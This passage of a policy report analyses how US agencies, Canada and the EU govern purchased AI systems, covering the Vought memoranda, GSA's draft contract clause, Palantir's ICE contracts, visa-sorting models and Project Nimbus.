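Taken together, the order, Vought's memorandum and the October guidance create a sequence that starts before the department signs anything:

1. The supplier hands over documents. The minimum is its acceptable use policy, a "card" summarising the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. For a riskier use, officials can also ask about training, content filters, bias tests and system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question.
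2. Users report outputs that seem to violate the principles. Vought required every agency to set up a process for this.
3. The department sends the contractor a written notice about the output.
4. The contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk.
5. If the contractor refuses to correct a violation, the department can terminate the contract for default. Under Trump's order, a supplier that an agency terminates for noncompliance, after a reasonable period to fix the problem, also pays the cost of decommissioning the model.

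If an analyst reports that a model rewrote a historical summary to flatter one political party, the contractor could change the system prompt or argue that the summary was accurate. A contractor that only resells another company's model may be unable to change anything without that company's help, a difficulty Vought acknowledged. The department's guidance also covers subcontractors, but a developer further up the supply chain may have no contract with the government.

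Vought also told agencies to label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label helps the government justify terminating a contract. It could also help in a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, where the government has to show that a supplier's false statement was material.

Officials may tailor the templates to the complexity and risk of a purchase. MeriTalk explains that they can adjust the documentation and enforcement provisions as long as they keep the underlying policy. For example, a program that summarises cybersecurity incidents might need little evidence of political neutrality, while a chatbot for the public might need a lot. This flexibility makes the guidance practical, but two suppliers of the same model could face different requirements. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports a concern that officials could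 apply the broad wording unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

Vought's requirements exempt national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. These are the systems most likely to harm foreigners abroad. Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable, and otherwise referred officials to existing policies such as Directive 3000.09. It is unclear how far the October guidance follows that encouragement.

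One of the required documents, the acceptable use policy, could have helped in the dispute with Anthropic, because it shows officials a supplier's restrictions before they sign, when they can still negotiate or choose another model. Vought asked for these policies a month before Hegseth told the department to use models free of policy constraints on lawful military uses. The two instructions are compatible, since officials have to know about a restriction to reject it.

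### The clause for civilian purchases

On 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic received formal notice of its supply chain risk designation, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a clause with much wider effects. GSA runs shared contracts that other agencies buy through. Its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also prohibit the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and would override any conflicting commercial terms.

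Suppose an agency bought a model to answer questions about parks and then used it to analyse foreign visitors' social media posts. If that use was lawful, the supplier could not have relied on its usage policy to object. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. A supplier would apparently have had to switch off a filter that enforced its policy, but it is less clear what would have happened to a refusal that came from training. The draft did not explain how a system could keep such a refusal and still obey the ban.

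Contractors objected to the scope of the draft, the broad licence and a ban on foreign AI components. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and published a revised clause on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describe the main changes:

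| | March draft | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Supplier's duty on the unbiased AI principles | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Ensure compliance |
| Named example of a dogma | DEI | None |
| The government's own tests | It can keep its benchmarks secret | It must disclose them if it cites bias as grounds for adverse action |
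| Decommissioning costs after termination | Supplier pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Supplier pays up to a preset cap, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem |

GSA therefore dropped the demand that most resembled the Pentagon's, but made the duty on ideology stricter. This suggests that an agency can insist on its own values for a model's answers without insisting that it be allowed to use the model for any lawful purpose.

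The narrower licence could give non-citizens some indirect protection, because an agency could not turn a model it bought for one purpose into a surveillance tool. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* quotes a licence "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. But the agency drafts the scope of work and could include surveillance in it. The supplier would also have trouble noticing a breach, because both versions limit its staff's access to government data. This limit protects the privacy of the people in that data but makes it harder to see what the agency is doing with the model.

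The June version applies only when a language model processes government data, and exempts models inside common products such as word processors. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, asked GSA in its comments to narrow this further and to require officials to record why the clause was needed before inserting it. The June clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 3 August, and the March draft had never taken effect. Pullin and her co-authors expected GSA to add the clause to existing contracts on its main purchasing schedule through a mass modification called Refresh 32. The clause binds no one until GSA finalises it, but agencies must still follow Vought's memorandum.

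### Testing for truth and neutrality

Part of the truth-seeking principle is easy to test. An agency can ask a model questions with known answers and count the errors. It can also ask questions that nobody can answer and count how often the model responds that the answer is unknown.

Vought suggests testing neutrality with pairs of prompts on political topics. An official might ask for 100 speeches in favour of various policies and 100 against them. If the model refused 2 of the first group and 30 of the second, the official would have reason to ask why. But the test cannot show whether such a difference is justified. If speeches on one side depend more often on a false claim, a truthful model should correct that side more often, and it will score as less neutral.

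Trump's definition of DEI has the same problem, but worse. The order lists unconscious bias as part of an ideology. Psychologists study unconscious bias and disagree about how well it predicts behaviour, and a truthful answer about that research has to use the concept. GSA dropped the reference to DEI, which makes the clause more even-handed on paper but doesn't help officials distinguish dogma from research findings.

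Supporters of the order have a reasonable starting point. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protecting Americans from outputs that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A federal employee who asks for a historical fact should get it, whatever the developer's politics. The order applies only to what the government buys, and it tells the government to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. It also gives suppliers some latitude by letting them meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle through disclosure of system prompts, evaluations or similar documents. Vought's memorandum asks suppliers mainly for documents and does not bar any model by name.

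Merve Hickok, writing in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. On 3 August, EPIC (2026) joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the principles from its clause because they considered them ill-defined, although the groups welcomed the end of the broad licence. These criticisms differ, but both can be right. A supplier may satisfy the rules for years with its own favourable test results, until an official dislikes an answer and interprets the word "dogma" broadly enough to cover it.

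The principles are even harder to apply to military work. The R Street Institute's Mark Dalton accepts that military AI needs factual accuracy, but asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. *Feature Comment* (also known by its subtitle, *Governance as a “Blocker”*) objects that Hegseth's January strategy made "model objectivity" a primary standard for purchases without defining it. When an analyst needs to know whether a foreign army will attack, there is no known outcome to check the model's assessment against. Officials could check many such forecasts afterwards, but that would measure accuracy over time, not whether any one answer was neutral.

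ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes Mystic Depot, a project in which the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for software to run government-defined benchmarks and for ways to write them. The benchmarks should have clear scoring criteria and be hard to game. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent gaming, because a developer cannot train a model on them. It also means that a supplier may learn what the government counts as neutral only after failing, which is why GSA's June rule on disclosure matters.

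### Do language models value lives differently by nationality?

A government might also care about biases other than domestic political ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models prefer some people's lives to others'. They showed each model many pairs of outcomes and made it choose the one it preferred from each pair. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favoured it.

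To compare nationalities, they varied both the country and the number of people saved from a terminal illness. They then calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

The ratio of ten is less precise than it sounds. The researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved. In a simplified version, the utility of saving *N* people is *a* × ln *N* + *b*, where *b* depends on the country and *a* measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number saved. The exchange rate between two countries is then *e* raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. With invented values of 1.15 for the gap and 0.5 for *a*, the rate is about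 10. If *a* is 1, the same gap gives a rate of about 3. A modest preference between countries can therefore produce a large exchange rate when *a* is small.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made a more basic objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that models' answers to questions about values change with small differences in format, and that forcing a choice can create the appearance of a preference. GPT-4o usually chose the neutral option when they included one in comparisons of this kind. That is good evidence against the model having a settled ranking of nationalities that it would state if asked.

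It is weaker evidence that the difference is harmless. Government work often forces a choice, such as which message to read first or which rescue team to send first. A model that calls all lives equal when it can might still favor some when it has to rank them. The forced-choice test at least resembles that situation, although choosing between two abstract sentences is very different from sorting real casualty reports.

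*LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025), a blog post by the pseudonymous Arctotherium, repeated the method on newer models, mostly with categories such as race, sex and immigration status. Most of the models heavily favoured some groups over others, but xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated them almost equally. The post has had no formal review, and its forced choices are open to the same objection as before. Still, the difference between suppliers suggests that a buyer could get different results by choosing a different model. Agencies now buy newer models than those in either study, so a buyer would have to test the current ones.

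### Whether the clause would reach such a difference

As worded, the clause probably does not cover a model that values lives differently by nationality. Its truth-seeking requirement applies when a user asks for facts or analysis, and asking whom to save is not a request for either. The requirement might apply if a model rated identical injuries as less serious in foreigners, since that would be an error of analysis.

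The neutrality principle applies even less well to a model that values lives differently by nationality. The ban on encoding ideological judgments covers only intentional acts by developers, and Mazeika and colleagues describe preferences that emerged in training without anyone choosing them. The ban on manipulating responses does not mention intent, but an official would have to identify the dogma behind the difference. Trump's definition of DEI lists discrimination by race and sex but not nationality. An official might still argue that a model that discounts American lives has absorbed an ideology, but that argument would be harder to make, and less likely to occur to anyone, if the model discounted foreign lives.

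The complaints process also favors Americans. It depends on agency staff noticing bad outputs, and foreigners will seldom see the outputs that concern them. Americans are more likely to be among the people reading the outputs. Neither group can enforce the principles, because the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

The documents that Vought lets agencies request would be more useful to foreigners than the principles. Agencies can ask for the results and methods of bias tests. He also notes that they will sometimes need benchmarks that compare a model's performance across languages, which could show that it misreads Dari or Hausa more often than English.

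An agency could use the same provision to ask for a test for nationality bias. It might give the model 1,000 pairs of casualty reports that differ only in the victims' nationality, have it rate each report for urgency, and limit how often the ratings within a pair may differ. It would also check that the differences do not consistently favour one nationality. The test would not involve ideology, and a supplier could check before delivery whether its model passed. For the military and intelligence systems that Vought exempted, however, the agency would decide whether to ask for the test.

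## Software used on migrants: the United States, Canada and the European Union

Immigration authorities run the civilian software that affects non-citizens most directly, using it to decide which visa applications need a closer look and whom to find and deport. The United States governs this software mainly through White House memoranda, but agencies can exempt their own systems from them. Canada requires officials to score each system, and the score determines their duties. The European Union has set its rules by statute, but the ones that matter most to migrants do not apply until December 2027.

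### What ICE ordered from Palantir

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people from inside the United States, ordered a system called ImmigrationOS from Palantir on 11 April 2025. The public notice of the award, ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), describes three functions:

- Targeting and prioritisation: "streamlining selection and apprehension operations", especially for affiliates of transnational criminal organisations, violent criminals and people who have overstayed visas.
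- Self-deportation tracking: near real-time information on who has left the country voluntarily.
- Immigration lifecycle: a faster process from identifying a person to removing them, including the logistics of deportation.

ICE modified an order under which Palantir already supplied its case management system, rather than writing a new contract. The modification was worth $30 million, and ICE asked for a prototype before 25 September. On 25 September ICE paid $29,898,236 for continued licences and maintenance, according to the renewal notice, ICE's *Investigative Case Management (ICM) Immigration OS Continued Support* (2025).

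ICE cited urgency as its legal ground for not holding a competition in April, claiming that no other company could provide the system "without causing unacceptable delays", according to *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) quotes another part of the justification, that Palantir has "deep institutional knowledge of ICE operations". Each contract Palantir wins strengthens that reason. The renewal notice again named Palantir, which had built the system, as the only possible source.

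Neither notice sets a limit on errors, requires a human to review the system's output or gives anyone a way to appeal. ICE may have put such terms in the detailed work statement or the older agreement, but it does not appear to have published any. The April notice uses the word "accurately" once, about statistics on departures.

ICE could have set an accuracy requirement without much difficulty. For example, it could have limited the share of people marked for arrest who turn out to have lawful status, and had someone outside the deportation branch check a sample each month. Small error rates matter at this scale. If 1 per cent of 100,000 removal records were out of date, officers could go looking for 1,000 people whose cases had changed.

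### Palantir's account and its critics

During Donald Trump's first term, Palantir said it would not work directly with Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch of ICE that carries out deportations, because of the risk of human rights violations. It supplied only the investigations division, although The Philadelphia Inquirer reports some overlap with raids on undocumented immigrants. Palantir dropped this company policy in 2025.

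Palantir explained the change to its employees on an internal page, which 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database* reproduces in full. It argued that voters in both parties now wanted stricter enforcement. It had started with a three-week trial to give officers better information about the criminal records and locations of people with a final order of removal. It described fragmented, unreliable data as a significant risk in immigration enforcement, and said its tools could "enable fair treatment and legal protections" for citizens and non-citizens. It also admitted that "there will be failures in the removal operations process" and that it could not address many of the risks.

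An officer with a current record is less likely to arrest someone who has won their case, but neither ICE nor Palantir has published figures on whether ImmigrationOS has reduced wrongful arrests. They declined to tell the Post how many people the system tracks, which agencies supply its data, or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, said only that Palantir had been a contractor for 14 years and that the department "looks holistically" at technology that can meet its needs. Palantir did say that the system does not track US citizens who are relatives of undocumented immigrants.

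Laura Rivera, an attorney at the advocacy group Just Futures Law, told 404 Media that Palantir's language about fair treatment "inverts the reality". One of her examples was a Maryland father whom the government deported to a foreign prison although a court had decided he could stay. Government lawyers called the deportation an administrative error, which fits Palantir's argument about bad records. But the government then resisted bringing him back, which better software would not have prevented. The American Immigration Council made a narrower criticism, summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir Awarded $30 Million to Build ImmigrationOS Surveillance Platform for ICE*. The council warned that errors in the system could lead to detention, loss of legal status or wrongful deportation, and that more precise targeting would require more intrusive access to personal information.

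Palantir also changed its employee code of conduct in March 2025. The old code rejected unfair treatment based on listed characteristics, including national origin and citizenship. The new one refers to legally protected characteristics, and US immigration law routinely treats people differently based on citizenship. A person familiar with the change told the Post that Palantir made it because of executive orders unrelated to ICE.

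In July 2025 Palantir wrote to Amnesty International that it was "not an oversight authority" for the executive branch. This position is close to the one the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to take. It leaves the protection of migrants to the rules that bind ICE.

### What the budget office requires for "high-impact" AI

The main rules come from two memoranda that Vought's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025, eight days before the award. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. In OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Vought presumes this for a list of uses. The list includes risk assessments of foreign nationals in connection with immigration, asylum, detention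 or permission to travel. It also includes facial recognition and tracking a person's location in law enforcement. For a high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions;
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not develop the system reviews;
3. monitor the system for harmful effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
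5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
7. let users and the public send feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system.

Agencies also have several ways to avoid these requirements. An official can determine in writing that a use on the list does not meet the definition. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. National security systems are also exempt, as they are from Vought's later memorandum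 on unbiased AI.

M-25-21 doesn't distinguish between citizens and non-citizens, so these practices protect an asylum seeker as much as an American. But Vought stated that the memo creates no rights for the public, so neither can sue over a breach. The Biden administration's version generally required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, but Vought left that duty out. Without that notice, people may not know that software was involved, which makes a chance to appeal much less useful.

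The second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, OMB, 2025), covers purchases. It requires contracts for high-impact AI to ensure compliance with the seven practices. An agency must also be able to test a system regularly. When it tests independently, it must use data it has defined itself, which the supplier should not see. The ImmigrationOS notices lack terms of this kind.

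M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and options that agencies exercise after that date. ICE renewed ImmigrationOS on 25 September, so M-25-22 did not require it to put any of these terms in the renewal. ICE had set that date as the prototype deadline in April, so the timing does not suggest that it was trying to avoid the memorandum. M-25-21 still applied to ImmigrationOS, because it covers systems already in use.

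### Homeland Security's inventory

Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. Homeland Security's January 2026 list had more than 200 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department rated 51 of them high-impact and another 46 "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Three of ICE's new entries were Palantir products, but FedScoop does not mention ImmigrationOS. It is unclear whether the department counts ImmigrationOS as AI or includes it in another entry.

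The most similar tool on the list is ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which uses generative AI to extract information for deportation officers from records such as warrants. 404 Media's *ELITE* reports that the tool's addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources, and that ICE uses it to find neighbourhoods to raid.

ELITE is one of the 46. Homeland Security reasoned that the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for any significant decision. Presumably officers decide whom to arrest on other grounds and use ELITE only to find where the person lives. That argument is reasonable for someone with a removal order but weak for anyone else at the address, because the address is what brought officers to the door. If ICE also uses ELITE to choose neighbourhoods, the addresses help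 determine whom it arrests.

The department gave similar reasons for most of the 46, describing the AI as support for a decision someone else makes. It did the same under the Biden-era rules. Just Security reported that the department rated some tools as not affecting rights because a human reviewed the output, and objected that people tend to defer to automated results. Under Vought's text, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human review alone is not enough to rule that out.

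Privacy reviews might have caught some of these problems. Palantir had told its employees that it was working with ICE to update the agency's privacy assessments. But Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published a legally required assessment for ELITE. ICE also gave new recruits access to restricted information in the app before they had passed background checks.

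Some tools that the department rated high-impact also lacked safeguards. ICE officers had used Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition and fingerprint app, since May 2025. In January 2026 ICE still had not completed an impact assessment for it, and there was no fail-safe and no way for a person to contest a match.

Homeland Security updated the list in July, three months after the compliance deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards but had also moved ICE's licence plate reader back to pilot status, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilots can be exempt from the seven practices, and the department gave no reason for the change. Customs and Border Protection lowered the rating of an identity app for travellers and deleted its earlier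 description of the app's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the department's file on a system contains less information after its rating is lowered.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate non-citizens awaiting a decision outside detention from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The department did not explain why, and people whom ICE supervised more closely because of a high score may never learn they had one.

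Palantir is getting more of this work. ABC Color's *Departamento de Seguridad Nacional de EE.UU. firma contrato de 1.000 millones* (2026) reports a $1 billion department-wide agreement, which Wired revealed in February. In October, Biometric Update's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (2026) reported that ICE had cancelled a planned competition for the system it uses to vet visa applicants and would move the system to a Palantir platform. ICE has not disclosed how it chose the company or whether the new version will use AI. If it does, the system will be a better test of the memoranda than ImmigrationOS, because M-25-22 would apply from the start and Vought presumes risk assessments of visa applicants to be high-impact.

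### How Canada turns a score into duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees the public service, issued it in 2019. It exempts national security systems, but it protects anyone about whom a department decides, whatever their citizenship. It works in five steps:

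1. Before using a system, officials complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards.
2. The questionnaire adds up points for risk.
3. If the safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the points available for them, it subtracts 15 per cent from the risk score.
4. The result, as a share of the maximum risk score, puts the system in one of four levels. Level I goes up to 25 per cent, level II up to 50 and level III up to 75.
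5. The department publishes the assessment and carries out the duties for that level.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one expert, or two at level IV |
| Notice | None | In plain language | Also a public description of how the system works |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision |
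| Explanation | General, for common results | On request after a refusal | With every refusal |

The 15 per cent reduction can move a system down a level. A hypothetical system that scores 58 per cent is at level III. If its safeguards earn enough points, the score falls to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3 per cent, which is level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision, and people it refuses get an explanation only if they ask. The reduction encourages departments to adopt safeguards such as consultation and data checks. However, an applicant may lose a human decision because the department improved its paperwork, and the officials who answer the questions usually want the system approved.

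The directive also requires departments that buy proprietary software to keep the right to test it and have outsiders audit it. ICE has published no comparable contract term for ImmigrationOS.

### Sorting visitor visas

The best-known Canadian example is the model that sorts visitor visa applications. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, started with a 2018 pilot on online applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes three such systems in place by 2020, including one for India. In January 2022, IRCC extended the sorting to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

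The model uses rules that come from officers and from data analysis (IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*). It identifies routine applications, such as those from certain people Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years, and automatically approves their eligibility (IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022). An officer then checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. The remaining applications are sorted by complexity and go to officers for a full assessment. IRCC (2022) promised in its public notice that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

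The published assessment rates the model at level II, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a question in Parliament. The government released the assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before the public notice but years after the pilot began.

The peer review is less satisfactory. The National Research Council, a government research body, wrote it in 2018, before the directive existed. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the dataset entry for the visa model, acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The department was then piloting the model on applications from one country, so the Council could not have checked how the expanded system treats applicants from Nigeria or Brazil.

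The directive would allow a machine to refuse visas at Level II. The department's own policy protects applicants better, because it allows only an officer to refuse a visa. The department could change that policy without breaking the directive, though it would have to update the assessment first.

Automatic approval can still put some applicants at a disadvantage. Those who do not get it face a full assessment and probably a longer wait, and an officer may suspect a problem with a file because it was classed as complex. If officers favoured some nationalities in the past, rules based on their decisions could favour them too. The department could publish approval rates and waiting times by nationality, for applications with and without automatic approval, so that outsiders could check for these disadvantages.

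No published audit or court ruling appears to have tested the sorting model. The closest case is *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), about Chinook, a separate tool that displays application data to officers. An applicant for a work permit argued that AI had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, and held that the test was whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. Under this ruling, applicants can still challenge a refusal but have little opportunity to challenge the sorting.

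The ordinary right to challenge a refusal is limited too. A refused applicant abroad has 60 days to ask the Federal Court for permission to bring a case, and most people applying to visit would find that too expensive. Refused applicants do get reasons, and in July 2025 the department began attaching officers' notes to some refusal letters.

### The EU's AI Act and its military exclusion

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places duties directly on the companies that sell AI and the authorities that use it. Ministries therefore do not have to negotiate these duties with suppliers, and suppliers cannot win contracts by offering to skip them.

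The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company does the work for an army or intelligence service. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers also argued that international law was a better framework for the use of lethal force. The Act therefore does not protect foreign civilians when a European army buys targeting software.

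The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a navy buys software that detects small boats and a coastguard later uses it to identify the migrants on board, the system must comply with the Act for that later use. The Act does not define national security, so a government might claim the exclusion for software that screens asylum seekers for links to terrorism. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in cases on communications data, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but it has not yet decided how far that principle applies to the AI Act.

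### High-risk duties for migration systems

For migration, asylum and border control, the Act treats four kinds of system as high-risk:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess the security, health or irregular migration risk of a person who enters or wants to enter;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, other than by checking travel documents.

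The supplier must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, build in logs and human oversight, and declare how accurate it is. In most migration cases the supplier certifies its own compliance. The authority must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and assign trained staff to oversee it. The authority must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, with exceptions for law enforcement. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

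Some of these protections are weaker for migrants than for other people. Two people must confirm a match from a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it, but a state can drop this rule for migration and asylum if the rule is disproportionate under its law. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not at borders. Campaigners wanted to ban lie detectors and individual risk profiling at borders, but lawmakers allowed both as high-risk uses. A system that only forecasts how many people will try to cross a stretch of border is not classified as high-risk, although a government could use the forecast to send patrols to turn them back.

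Suppliers can also declare that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Homeland Security exempted ELITE in a similar way, but the European exemption is harder to use because suppliers must document their reasoning for regulators and can never claim it for a system that profiles people. A European version of Canada's visa model would probably count as profiling, because it would evaluate applicants using their personal data. ELITE might fall outside the migration list altogether, because it locates people whom ICE has already identified.

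The right to an explanation may not help applicants abroad. The Act applies to affected people "located in the Union", so an authority could argue that someone who applied for a visa in Lagos cannot invoke this right. The supplier and the authority would still have their other duties.

### A register that migrants cannot read

Suppliers must list most high-risk systems in a public EU database. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and designated national authorities can read. Even these entries omit both the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the authority's fundamental rights assessment.

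Governments can fairly hide the details of a security check from people who want to evade it, but not the existence of a system that sorts visa applications. Canada publishes its assessment of one such system, and even Homeland Security, despite the faults of its inventory, names ELITE and explains why it does not consider the tool high-impact. A European migrant support group might not know there was a system to ask about.

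None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and moved the date for migration systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave the EU's large migration databases, including the Visa Information System, until the end of 2030 to comply.

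Until then, migrants must rely on older law. EU data protection law applies regardless of nationality and restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing. The EU's Visa Code entitles refused applicants to reasons and an appeal. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not screen air passengers with self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because a passenger might be unable to challenge a result nobody could explain.

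### What the affected person gets

| | United States: ICE enforcement tools | Canada: visitor visa sorting | EU: high-risk migration systems from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software was involved | None required | General public notice | Individual notice, with exceptions for law enforcement |
| Explanation of its role | None required | On request after a refusal | On request, unless other law restricts it |
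| Human review | "When appropriate", if the tool is high-impact and ICE has not waived the duty | An officer makes every refusal | Trained staff oversee the system |
| Outside challenge | To the deportation, where the law allows it | Federal Court, with permission | Complaint to a regulator, and any appeal under visa or asylum law |

The systems in the table do different jobs. A visa applicant has asked the government for a decision and can expect a letter, but ICE would defeat its own purpose if it warned people that officers were coming. That justifies secrecy only until the arrest. ICE could require ImmigrationOS to record which database produced each lead and how old the information was, and could give that record to the person after detaining them. Someone arrested because of an outdated file could then point out the mistake. Without such a requirement, most people ICE detains could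 not use the Privacy Act to see the record, because the act covers only citizens and permanent residents. They could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which anyone can use, whatever their nationality, but that act lets ICE withhold some law enforcement information, and the answer might come after they had been deported.

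## Project Nimbus and Microsoft in Israel: supplier terms and a foreign military customer

Very few Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank are citizens of Israel, and the rest cannot vote for its parliament. Israeli agencies hold large amounts of data about Palestinians in both territories, some of it on servers that American companies run. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli state under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus, which reportedly stops them from enforcing their own terms of service. Microsoft sold cloud services to the Israeli Ministry of Defense on its standard terms, and in September 2025 it used those terms to cut off some of the services a military intelligence unit was buying.

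### What Israel has confirmed about Nimbus and what comes from leaks

Israel awarded the Nimbus cloud contract to Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in April 2021. *Protest disrupts Amazon CTO's AI summit presentation on Israel cloud contract* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the Finance Ministry valued it at about $1.2 billion and said it would pay for data centres inside Israel and wider use of cloud services across government. The contract is not public, but a Finance Ministry lawyer told journalists in 2021 that the companies could not shut down services in response to a boycott or deny them to particular government bodies.

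Google therefore cannot serve the health ministry while refusing to serve the army. The Intercept (2025) linked Amazon's cloud business to Rafael and IAI, two state-owned arms makers whose weapons Israel has used throughout the war in Gaza.

Most of the other known terms come from Finance Ministry documents leaked to the Guardian, which reported on them in October 2025 with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

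| Term | Basis |
|---|---|
| The companies may not deny service to particular government bodies | Finance Ministry lawyer, on the record, 2021 |
| They may not suspend or restrict Israel's use, even if it breaks their terms of service | Leaked documents |
| Israel may use any service on offer if it obeys Israeli law, respects copyright and does not resell the technology | Finance Ministry analysis among the leaked documents |
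| They must signal to Israel when they give its data to a foreign authority under a secrecy order | Leaked documents |

If the documents are accurate, the terms Israel obtained in 2021 favor the customer more than the "any lawful use" terms the Pentagon demanded in January 2026, because the Nimbus contract also removes the supplier's main remedy if the customer breaks the rules.

According to a Guardian report summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Israeli officials feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw, and that people abroad would sue the companies over the use of their technology in the occupied territories. The first fear was reasonable, although Google kept the contract. Swissinfo's *Google's business dealings with Israel* reports that Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against the contract.

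Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks. The first statement could be consistent with the leaked documents, since a ministry may agree to follow Google's policy in a contract that forbids Google to cut it off for violating it. The second is harder to reconcile with a July 2024 speech by Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the Israeli army's computing centre. In a recording obtained by +972 and Local Call, she confirmed that the army was using commercial cloud storage and AI in Gaza, and her slides showed the logos of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024)). Her speech does not establish which company did which work, or whether the army bought these services through Nimbus.

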